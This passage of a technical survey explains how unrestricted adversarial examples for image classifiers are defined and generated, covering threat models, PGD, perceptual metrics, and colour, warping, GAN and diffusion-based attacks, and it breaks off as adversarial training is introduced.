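# Evaluating defences of image classifiers against strong unrestricted adversarial examples

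## What makes an adversarial example unrestricted

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but some of those mistakes are ones no person would make, and an attacker can cause them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to make a model give a wrong answer that people would not give. For most of the field's history, the typical example was a photograph with a faint, computed pattern added. Viewers don't notice the pattern, but it changes the classifier's label, for instance from "bicycle" to "bird".

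An unrestricted adversarial example may differ visibly from the original image, so long as people still give it its correct label. The attacker may recolour a shirt, change a texture or produce an entirely new picture. Researchers took up such images partly because small changes became less effective. According to *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), small pixel changes increasingly fail to mislead classifiers as defences improve, particularly when the attacker has to prepare the images on one model and use them on another.

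Defenders can train the classifier on attacked images (adversarial training), clean each image before classifying it, or start from a more robust network. Comparing these defences requires agreeing on what the attacker may do and how to measure the damage.

### The attacker and the score

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and can query. The goal may be to get any wrong label or a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there is no claim about the defence that an experiment could contradict.

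In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence, including the gradients, which measure how the model's output changes when each pixel value changes slightly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit pictures and read the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Small secrets are acceptable if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them, such as random numbers that the defence generates anew for every picture.

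A transfer attack uses images made against one model to fool another. This often works even when the two models have different architectures and training data. An attacker designs an adaptive attack for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluations without one as having very limited value, because an off-the-shelf attack can fail against a model that is still vulnerable. For example, some defences distort the model's gradients ("gradient masking"), which can stop attacks that follow gradients without removing the images that would mislead the model. A transfer attack can expose this because it doesn't need the defended model's gradients.

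Random testing is easy, but it can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for directly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Researchers report the outcome as one of two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Most papers calculate it using only images the model classified correctly before the attack, but some do not. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800, the attack success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because they have different denominators. Both also depend on the strength of the attack. A measured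 robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same threat model can only lower it.

### Distance limits and projected gradient descent

The standard way to keep an attacker from simply replacing the picture is a limit on distance. A norm-bounded attack may change pixel values only within a fixed numerical distance of the original image. This remains the textbook definition in current work. *SDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness, writes an adversarial example $x'$ as one that satisfies

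$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_k$ the model's score for label $k$, and $\epsilon$ the attacker's budget. The subscript $p$ selects the measure of distance. With $p=\infty$ (the L-infinity distance) only the largest change to any single value counts. With $p=2$ (the L2 distance) one squares all the changes, adds them and takes the square root, as for a straight line in ordinary space.

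Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to 8, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. L-infinity and L2 distances can rank changes very differently. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adding 8/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 image gives an L2 distance of about 12.2. Changing one channel of one pixel by 200/255 gives an L2 distance of only 0.78, but the change is 25 times the L-infinity limit.

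The usual white-box attack within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update for the L-infinity case, which with the gradient taken at the current image is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

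The loss $L$ grows as the network, with parameters $\theta$, does worse on the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original back to the edge of that set. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a value of 120 that keeps rising goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stops. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

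Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which was somewhat optimistic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. On one model the computed gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, and PGD achieved little. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which cannot change any label, made the attack work much better. Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD, another white-box attack and a fourth attack that uses only queries, all without hand-tuning. They propose it as a minimal test for any new defence.

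Suppose an attacker darkens a red shirt by lowering its red values from 230 to 30. The change is 200/255, which is 25 times the limit of 8/255. A PGD attack under that limit could not produce this image, because the projection would stop each value at 222. Yet anyone would still recognize the shirt. A good AutoAttack score at 8/255 is therefore no evidence of whether a classifier would classify the darkened shirt correctly.

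A defence with a mathematical proof of robustness to small changes can still fail badly against unrestricted examples. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that was certified to limit the success rate of attacks to 5.8% if they changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of altering existing digits, they used a generative network to produce new ones that the classifier got wrong. Human annotators gave 88.8% of these the intended label. Song and colleagues point out that the proof is still valid because it covers a different threat model.

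Researchers keep the distance limits mostly because they are convenient. If the change to a picture is small enough, they can assume, without looking at it, that the correct label has not changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but they expect a classifier that fails under it to fail under more realistic ones too. A classifier that withstands norm-bounded attacks may still fail against more realistic attacks.

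### From pixel distance to perceptual distance

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Blur is the stock example, since it alters the look of a picture a great deal while moving it only a short L2 distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a learned measure in its place, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). One runs both images through a trained image network and compares the values that its layers compute along the way:

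$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \left\| w_l \odot \left(u_{l,p} - v_{l,p}\right) \right\|^2.$$

Here $u_{l,p}$ is the vector of values at position $p$ in layer $l$ for the image $x$, rescaled to unit length, and $v_{l,p}$ is the same for $x'$. The weights $w_l$ set how much each entry counts, and $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer, so the formula averages over the positions in each layer and then sums over the layers.

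Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. On these two-way choices, L2 distance scored 63.2% agreement with people. Three standard networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% even before being fitted to the judgments. A human judge would score 73.9%, because people disagree with one another. LPIPS clearly matches human judgment better than L2 distance does, though not perfectly.

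*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines a threat model that limits attacks by a learned measure of visual similarity, such as LPIPS, instead of a pixel distance. Ideally the limit would be the point at which people can no longer tell two images apart, but no formula gives that point, so the paper uses a version of LPIPS without the fitted weights and requires $d(x,x') \leq \epsilon$. It describes most norm-bounded attacks as nearly contained in the set of imperceptible changes. A printed patch stuck onto the scene is visible and so falls outside that set, but it counts as an unrestricted attack because it doesn't change the true class.

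Researchers disagree about how far LPIPS can be trusted here. Laidlaw and colleagues had people rate seven kinds of attack and found that LPIPS tracked their judgments well. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Stein and colleagues in which standard perceptual metrics did not necessarily match human perception.

### Two definitions of "unrestricted"

Without any distance limit, only human judgment is left to separate a successful attack from a picture that has simply become something else. Song and colleagues put this in set notation. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people give to an image $x$, let $f(x)$ be the model's label, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

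$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples include every norm-bounded example and many others. For instance, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new one in another font and a smaller size, and drivers would still recognise it.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea in the rules of a proposed contest over pictures of birds and bicycles. An attack succeeds when all the human judges agree that the image unambiguously shows one class and the model assigns it the other with high confidence. The model may decline to answer. The attacker does not have to stay close to an original image or even start from one, so an ordinary photograph found by trial and error also counts. Changes can be noticeable. For example, a bicycle with a garish sticker across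 its frame is allowed if every judge still says it is a bicycle.

Fazlija and colleagues define the term much more narrowly. They start from an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly, and apply to it a transformation that no pixel-distance limit characterises. The result $x'$ has to meet three conditions. The label that human annotators most often choose must be the same for $x'$ as for $x$. The model's label for $x'$ must differ from it. And people must not notice the change, which Fazlija and colleagues express as

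$$\left|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\right| \leq \Delta,$$

where $R_H$ is a human rating of how modified an image looks and $\Delta$ is a small tolerance, 0.2 in their own human study. The definition leaves out images that a generator makes from scratch, because these have no original to compare with. It also leaves out photographs that the model got wrong to begin with; otherwise an attacker could claim success by doing nothing.

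Laidlaw and colleagues call a change imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered image from the original. Fazlija and colleagues require only that the altered image, on its own, look no more tampered with than real images from the same source. A shirt changed from bright red to dark maroon meets the second definition if the maroon looks natural, even though anyone comparing the two pictures would immediately see the difference.

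Applied to the same four images, each of which keeps its label and makes the model confidently wrong, the definitions come apart as follows.

| Image | L-infinity limit of 8/255 | Indistinguishable from the original (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Unrestricted, per Fazlija and colleagues | Unrestricted, per Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, at most 8/255 per value | yes | usually | no | yes |
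| Shirt recoloured by 200/255, natural-looking | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cyclist with a bright green face | no | no | no | yes |
| New picture from a generator | no | no | no | yes |

Fazlija and colleagues list unnoticed modification among the properties that earlier benchmark and competition papers informally assumed, and they cite the paper by Brown and colleagues as an example. But Brown and colleagues' contest rules have no such condition, and attackers may submit "arbitrary unambiguous inputs". Brown and colleagues also require annotators to agree unanimously on an image's label, whereas Fazlija and colleagues would accept a three-to-two vote among five annotators.

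Under all the definitions, the attacker faces no limit on pixel distance, but human viewers must still see the image as having its true label. Some researchers also require the change to be imperceptible. An attack that turns faces green may therefore have a very high success rate without that requirement and a rate of zero with it.

### The networks on both sides

The backbone is the network architecture that does the classifying, and nearly all the relevant work uses one of two kinds. One kind, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. A 5-by-5 filter on a grey image needs only 25 weights because the network reuses them at every position, whereas connecting a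 single unit to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would take 10,000. The next layer applies filters to these maps, often after a pooling step that shrinks them, so units in later layers respond to larger regions of the image. The last layers turn the result into one score per label. The network therefore combines neighbouring pixels before distant ones, and it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears.

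A vision transformer has far less of this built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each into a list of numbers and maps that list to a vector. A 224-by-224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with 768 colour values in each. The model adds a learned code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector in front to collect the information for the final label. In the self-attention layers that follow, the model computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others and mixes their vectors accordingly, so opposite corners of the picture can influence each other from the first layer. Vision transformers need a lot of training data. When trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional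 networks of similar size. With 300 million training images, the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Anyone comparing the robustness of the two kinds has to check that the training data did not cause the difference.

Diffusion models generate images, and both attackers and defenders use them. The form in common use goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The forward process adds random noise to an image in many small steps, and one can jump straight to step $t$ with a formula that Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive from scratch:

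$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is now Gaussian noise (no longer the attacker's budget), and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.9$, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.1$, the weights are swapped. To reverse this process, a network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. The model subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats these steps until a clean image remains. If it starts from pure noise, it produces a new image.

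A defender can instead start the reverse process partway. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this defence, diffusion purification, under the name DiffPure. It uses the incoming, possibly attacked image as $x_0$, adds a moderate amount of noise, runs the reverse process and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. There must be enough noise to remove the attack, but not so much that it destroys the content that determines the label. Nie and colleagues expect an intermediate amount to work because they think of the attack as small local structure, which noise destroys before it destroys the object. That argument does not obviously cover a recoloured shirt, because the change is neither small nor local.

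## How strong unrestricted attacks are made

An attacker who is free to recolour a shirt still has to find a colour that makes the classifier wrong, and nearly every unrestricted attack finds one by search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, write the search as

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ being natural}.$$

The loss $L$, for a classifier $f$ and the correct label $y$, is the one that PGD maximises, but the constraint is that the image must look natural. Nobody has a formula for "natural" that a computer could check as it checks a pixel distance. Attackers therefore pick an operation whose results usually look plausible, such as changing colours, warping the image slightly or running an image generator, and search over its settings instead of over the pixels. The main families of attack correspond to these operations.

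### Colour and texture

The earliest colour attack, which Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018 and later papers call SemAdv or SAE, has only two settings. As Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, describe it, the attacker converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness and shifts the first two:

$$(h, s, v) \mapsto (h + \delta_h,\; s + \delta_s,\; v).$$

The random shifts $\delta_h$ and $\delta_s$ are the same at every pixel. Brightness doesn't change, so outlines and shading remain. The attacker needs no gradient and can draw new shifts until the label changes. However, a shift that turns a red shirt green also gives the wearer's face an unnatural colour. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, say that people easily spot the results.

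Their own attack, cAdv, gets its colours from a colourisation network. Such a network takes the lightness channel $X_L$ of a picture, a few colour hints $X_{ab}$ and a mask $M$ marking where the hints go, and fills in the remaining colours as they might appear in a real photograph. The attacker leaves the network $\mathcal{C}$ alone and optimises the hints and the mask:

$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(f(\mathcal{C}(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big),$$

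where $J$ is the classifier's loss for a wrong label $t$ of the attacker's choosing. The resulting changes are large but smooth, and they follow the borders of objects. Bhattad and colleagues also tried altering the network's weights. That was easier to optimise but gave unrealistic colours, often ones common in photographs of the target class. In one example the road under a car turned from grey to blue and the classifier's answer became "tench", a fish.

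A road is nearly always grey, but an umbrella could be any colour. To keep objects like the road believable, Bhattad and colleagues divide the image into eight segments by colour and measure how uncertain the colourisation network is about each. They then give the network 50 hints from the true colours of the four least ambiguous segments, so most of the change falls on the more ambiguous ones. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) similarly recolours selected regions within ranges that people find natural.

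Yuan and colleagues think such safeguards leave the attacker too little room, so that the images rarely fool other models. Their attack, Natural Color Fool (NCF), allows bigger changes but borrows them from real scenes. A segmentation model first labels the regions of the picture as sky, car, mountain and so on. For each kind of region NCF has a library of 20 colour distributions taken from photographs, and it picks one at random. It mixes the picks in proportion to the area each region covers, which gives a target distribution $H$, and then maps every pixel's colour $x$ to

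$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x\,T^\top = \Sigma_H.$$

The means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ describe the distribution of the three colour channels in the original and in the target, and the 3-by-3 matrix $T$ makes the original's distribution match the target's. NCF scores 50 such recolourings on a surrogate model that the attacker has, and keeps the most damaging. It then adjusts $T$ by gradient steps, changing no entry by more than 0.2, and repeats the procedure ten times from new random picks. The gradient search adjusts only nine numbers, whereas a 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 colour values. This may be part of why the recolourings also fool other models, since nine numbers can hardly be tailored to the quirks of one network.

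Texture attacks alter finer patterns. In tAdv, also by Bhattad and colleagues, the attacker changes the pixels directly to minimise a weighted sum of two losses. The first is the classifier's loss for the target label, and the second measures how far the picture's texture statistics (correlations between the feature maps of a trained network) are from those of another image. Texture from a random image leaves visible traces, so the attacker uses the target-class image whose features are closest to those of the victim picture. The attacker also has to stop early, after 14 optimisation steps in the standard setting, because otherwise the photograph starts to look like a painting.

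### Warping the picture

Geometric attacks keep the colours and move them. The attacker chooses a small displacement $\tau(u)$ for each position $u$ and sets

$$x'(u) = x(u + \tau(u)),$$

interpolating where the displaced point falls between pixels. The objective is again the classifier's loss, now maximised over $\tau$. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describe several versions from 2017 and 2018. Xiao and colleagues learn the whole displacement field, Alaifari and colleagues apply small deformations one after another, and Engstrom and colleagues found that plain shifts and rotations were enough to fool networks.

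Warping can change pixel values a lot with little effect on how an image looks, which is the opposite of blur. If a black line on white paper moves by one pixel, some values along its edge change by 255, almost 32 times the usual limit of 8, but no viewer would care. Warping gives the attacker less freedom than changing colours does. *SCA* (2024), which presents a diffusion attack, reviews the earlier families and lists the difficulty of keeping warped images natural as the main limit of warping attacks.

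### Searching a generator's latent code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into a picture. Its training pits it against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. An attacker can therefore search over codes:

$$\max_{z} L\big(f(G(z, y)),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the label the generator is asked to depict. Song and colleagues made their unrestricted digits in 2018 this way. They kept $z$ close to a random starting code and required an auxiliary classifier, trained along with the GAN, to still give the intended label. That classifier stands in for the human judge, and it is of course a neural network too.

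Poursaeed and colleagues wanted finer control and used StyleGAN, a generator with two kinds of internal variables. In a model of bedrooms, the style variables set the camera's viewpoint, the choice of furniture and the colours, depending on the layer, while the noise variables set small random details. With $s$ for style and $n$ for noise, each step of the attack updates

$$s \leftarrow s - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_s J(f(g(s,n)),\, t)\big)$$

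and does the same for $n$ with its own step size. Here $g$ produces the picture and $t$ is either a chosen wrong label or the one the classifier considers least likely. For the least-likely label, two to ten steps usually suffice. Changing the noise alters details that people barely notice. Changing the style can alter the pose or even add and remove objects. To attack an existing photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues first search for the $s$ and $n$ that reproduce it.

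According to *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), GANs are poorly suited to making unrestricted adversarial examples. A GAN learns to make images from random codes, and pushing a code along the classifier's gradient makes it unlike the codes the GAN was trained on, so image quality drops. Worse, the codes are short and the generator is very sensitive to changes in them. A push towards the label "cat" can therefore produce an actual cat when the attacker wanted a dog, and the attack success rate would include that image even though the classifier labelled it correctly.

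### Inverting a photograph and perturbing its latent

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating unrestricted adversarial examples. The two main ways to use a diffusion model without retraining it are perturbing a latent and guiding the denoising with a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put these in separate classes in their survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*.

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) of Chen, Li and colleagues perturbs a latent of Stable Diffusion. This model compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers $z_0$, does its noising and denoising there, and decodes the result. ACA begins by running the denoising backwards. That is possible with DDIM, a sampling method that adds no fresh randomness. At each step the network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current latent, and the inversion computes

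$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta.$$

The fraction is an estimate of the clean latent, and the rest of the formula brings this estimate to the next noise level. After $T$ steps the photograph has become a noise-like latent $z_T$, and ordinary denoising from $z_T$ should recover the photograph.

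In practice the recovery drifts. Stable Diffusion follows a text prompt, here an automatic caption of the photograph, and its usual setting strengthens the prompt's influence by a factor of 7.5, which also magnifies the small errors of each inversion step. ACA corrects this by tuning the embedding of the empty prompt separately at every step until the denoising retraces the inversion. Only then does the attack proper begin:

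$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{ce}\big(f(\bar z_0), y\big) - \beta\,L_{mse}(\bar z_0, z_0), \qquad \bar z_0 = \Omega(z_T + \delta), \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa.$$

$\Omega$ is the complete denoising process, and the formula leaves out the decoding step before the classifier. The first term rewards misclassification and the second, with $\beta = 0.1$, penalises distance from the original. So the perturbation is still limited, but the limit applies to the starting noise, where a small change can alter the image's texture, colour or shape.

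The gradient with respect to $z_T$ runs through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Chen, Li and colleagues replace this chain of derivatives with a constant. With the noise held fixed in the forward formula, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or about 14.58 at the last of Stable Diffusion's 1,000 steps. The exact value doesn't matter, because the update normalises the gradient and keeps only its signs. In effect, their attack, ACA, finds the direction in which to change the final latent $z_0$ and changes the starting noise $z_T$ in the same direction. This is a crude approximation, because the network predicts the noise afresh at every step.

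DiffAttack, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, also perturbs an inverted latent but minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{attack} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{transfer} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{structure}.$$

The attack loss is the negative of the surrogate's classification loss. The transfer loss is computed from the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image is tied to each word of the prompt. For a picture of a dog, the map for "dog" normally has its highest values over the dog. DiffAttack minimises the variance of that map, which spreads the attention evenly over the picture. The reasoning is that a diffusion model has also learned to recognise objects, so an image that disrupts its recognition as well should fool more classifiers. The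 structure loss keeps the self-attention maps, which capture the layout, close to those of the unperturbed latent.

A still simpler variant, described in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), uses no diffusion steps. It directly optimises the compressed latent of a diffusion model's autoencoder, then decodes it into an image.

### Steering the generation

With the other method the attacker lets the diffusion model produce a picture and interferes along the way. AdvDiff starts from random noise and asks the model for, say, a mushroom. After each ordinary denoising step it nudges the result, $x$, towards a wrong label $y'$:

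$$x \leftarrow x + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log p_f(y' \mid x).$$

Here $p_f$ is the target classifier's probability, $s$ sets the strength, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step. Diffusion models already used the same kind of term, called classifier guidance, to make an image fit its own label better. Dai and colleagues use it to push the image towards a different label while the model still generates a mushroom. AdvDiff also adds the classifier's gradient at the finished image to the initial noise and generates again from there.

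AdvDiffuser, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, inserts a short PGD attack after each denoising step. The L2 budget of that attack is a fixed fraction of the step's noise variance, so it shrinks as the picture nears completion, and the attack stops early if the classifier is already wrong. When there is a reference photograph, AdvDiffuser also protects its main object. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for locating the regions that most affect a classifier's answer, to compute a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, and combines

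$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{obj}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot \hat x_{t-1},$$

where $x^{obj}_{t-1}$ is the reference with the appropriate amount of noise and $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the attacked image. Most of the change ends up in the background. *ScoreAdv* (2025) has a similar design with a different saliency method.

Dai and colleagues object to inserting PGD because it departs from the sampling process the model was built for and can harm quality. Chen, Gao and colleagues rely on the later denoising steps to remove any conspicuous noise. Both attacks take the gradient of a classifier on half-finished, noisy images, and this shared weakness may matter more than their difference. Classifiers learn from clean images, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, point out that classifiers' output on noisy images is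 biased.

### Why effectiveness and realism conflict

A strong attack optimises against its target or transfers to models the attacker has never seen, and its images still look like ordinary photographs. Each of these properties is fairly easy to achieve alone. For example, an attacker with white-box access can usually find some image that fools the model. But optimising hard against one surrogate model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities. Chen, Chen and colleagues interpret the noise-like patterns of pixel attacks as overfitting to the surrogate. Broad changes of colour or content transfer better, but people are more likely to notice them.

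Several attacks have a setting that controls this trade-off between keeping the image realistic and fooling the classifier. In cAdv, more colour hints keep the colours closer to the original but leave fewer ways to fool the classifier. With 500 hints, however, the optimisation is so constrained that the colours become unrealistic again. In DiffAttack, the setting is the number of inversion steps. More steps bring the latent closer to pure noise, so a perturbation passes through more denoising steps and can distort the whole picture. With too few steps, the latent stays so close to the photograph that the attack has little room to fool the classifier.

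More accurate gradients don't necessarily make an attack stronger. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate attack images from a text instruction, with no source photograph. They argue that sending the exact gradient back through the whole denoising process may produce an adversarial example for the diffusion model itself. The image then doesn't match the instruction, and the classifier is correct to label it differently. Approximate gradients avoid this problem, but they point in different directions at different steps, so later steps undo the changes made by earlier ones. As a compromise, Hu and colleagues estimate the finished image from the current step, using one to four large denoising steps, and take the classifier's gradient on that estimate.

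### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Jiang, Chen and colleagues treat the conflict as a problem of preference alignment, which means tuning a generator towards what its users prefer. The attacker wants the image both to stay close to the original and to fool classifiers. Optimising a weighted sum of these preferences encourages reward hacking, because the easiest way to fool more classifiers is to spoil the picture. Their attack, APA, therefore handles the two preferences one after the other.

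In its first stage, APA trains a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights (a LoRA) on the one photograph under attack, by maximising

$$R_s(\Delta\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2.$$

This is the usual training objective for a diffusion model, where $c$ is the prompt and $\Delta\theta$ is the add-on. After training, the model tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed latent. In the second stage, the attack, APA combines the two diffusion methods by perturbing the inverted latent and steering each denoising step with the surrogate's gradient. To avoid noisy inputs, it gives the surrogate an estimate of the clean image, blended with the original when the estimate is still poor. To limit overfitting, it averages gradients over the intermediate images. The attack can still damage the picture, but the model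 trained in the first stage tends to move the result back towards the original.

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another diffusion attack, mainly solves the memory problem that led ACA to use its crude gradient. It runs two coupled copies of the latent through the diffusion steps and updates them in turn, each from the other, which makes every step exactly reversible. The computer can then reconstruct intermediate states during the gradient calculation instead of storing them all, so this part of the memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. In the paper's ablation test, peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

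IDATA also restricts where the perturbation goes. A wavelet transform splits the latent into fine detail and a coarse part with a quarter of the entries, and the attack changes only the coarse part. Pan and colleagues present this as good for both transfer and appearance, but their ablation supports only the benefit to appearance. Without the reversible steps, the restriction lowered the LPIPS distance from 0.162 to 0.143 and average attack success by 2.7 percentage points. The pattern was the same with the reversible steps.

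Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, try to send the damage elsewhere in the picture. Strong steering distorts the main subject, so they add a second, less prominent object, the "carrier", before attacking. Their method rescales the classifier's gradient to a fixed overall size at each step. The change to the subject is then proportional to

$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2 + \|g_C\|^2 + \|g_R\|^2}},$$

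where the $g$ terms are the gradients on the subject, the carrier and the rest. Suppose the subject's gradient has size 4 and the rest has size 3. The ratio is 0.8. A carrier with a gradient of size 5 brings it down to about 0.57, provided the other two stay the same, which the proof assumes and a real picture need not obey.

The carriers that transfer best resemble the target class, and in the extreme case the carrier belongs to that class. If the target label is "teapot" and the carrier is a teapot, the predicted label matches an object in the picture. This seems to fail Fazlija and colleagues' definition, which requires the original to have exactly one correct label.

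Most of these attacks need gradients from the victim or from a surrogate that resembles it. Query attacks avoid that, and the obstacle has been their cost. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier one, Latent-HSJA, which searches a GAN's latent space using only the victim's labels. It needs up to 20,000 queries and a generator specialised in one subject, such as faces. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, build the queries into the denoising itself. They invert the photograph, denoise it step by step, and after each step estimate the victim's gradient from its output probabilities. One of the six estimators they adapt is

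$$\hat g = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x - \eta u_k)}{2q\eta}\,u_k, \qquad S(x) = \log p_f(y_{tar} \mid x).$$

The attacker moves the latent slightly in a random direction $u_k$, then in the opposite direction, and checks which move makes the wrong label $y_{tar}$ more probable. This label is the class that the victim model currently ranks second. Averaging the results over enough directions approximates the gradient that AdvDiff would have computed. The attack takes 720 queries per image in the main comparison. Because it uses no surrogate model, it avoids overfitting to one.

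The estimates are poor when the attack makes few queries per step, so Chen, Cheng and colleagues offer two ways to make better use of the diffusion model. One adds the second-choice class to the prompt guidance. This strengthens the attack and needs only one extra query per step, but at high settings features of that class appear in the image. The other searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding, which preserves the image better but needs many more queries. Both methods require the victim classifier's probabilities, which a deployed classifier that returns only a label would not provide.

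## The case for adversarial training, and how far it carries over to unseen attacks

Unrestricted attacks search for an image on which the classifier's loss is high. In adversarial training, the defender runs a similar search during training and teaches the classifier to label the images it finds correctly. This takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but adversarial training has the best record of any defence against people who try to break it. Almost all of that record concerns norm-bounded attacks, though, and unrestricted changes such as recolouring a shirt can exceed those bounds.

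### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the form that nearly everyone still uses:

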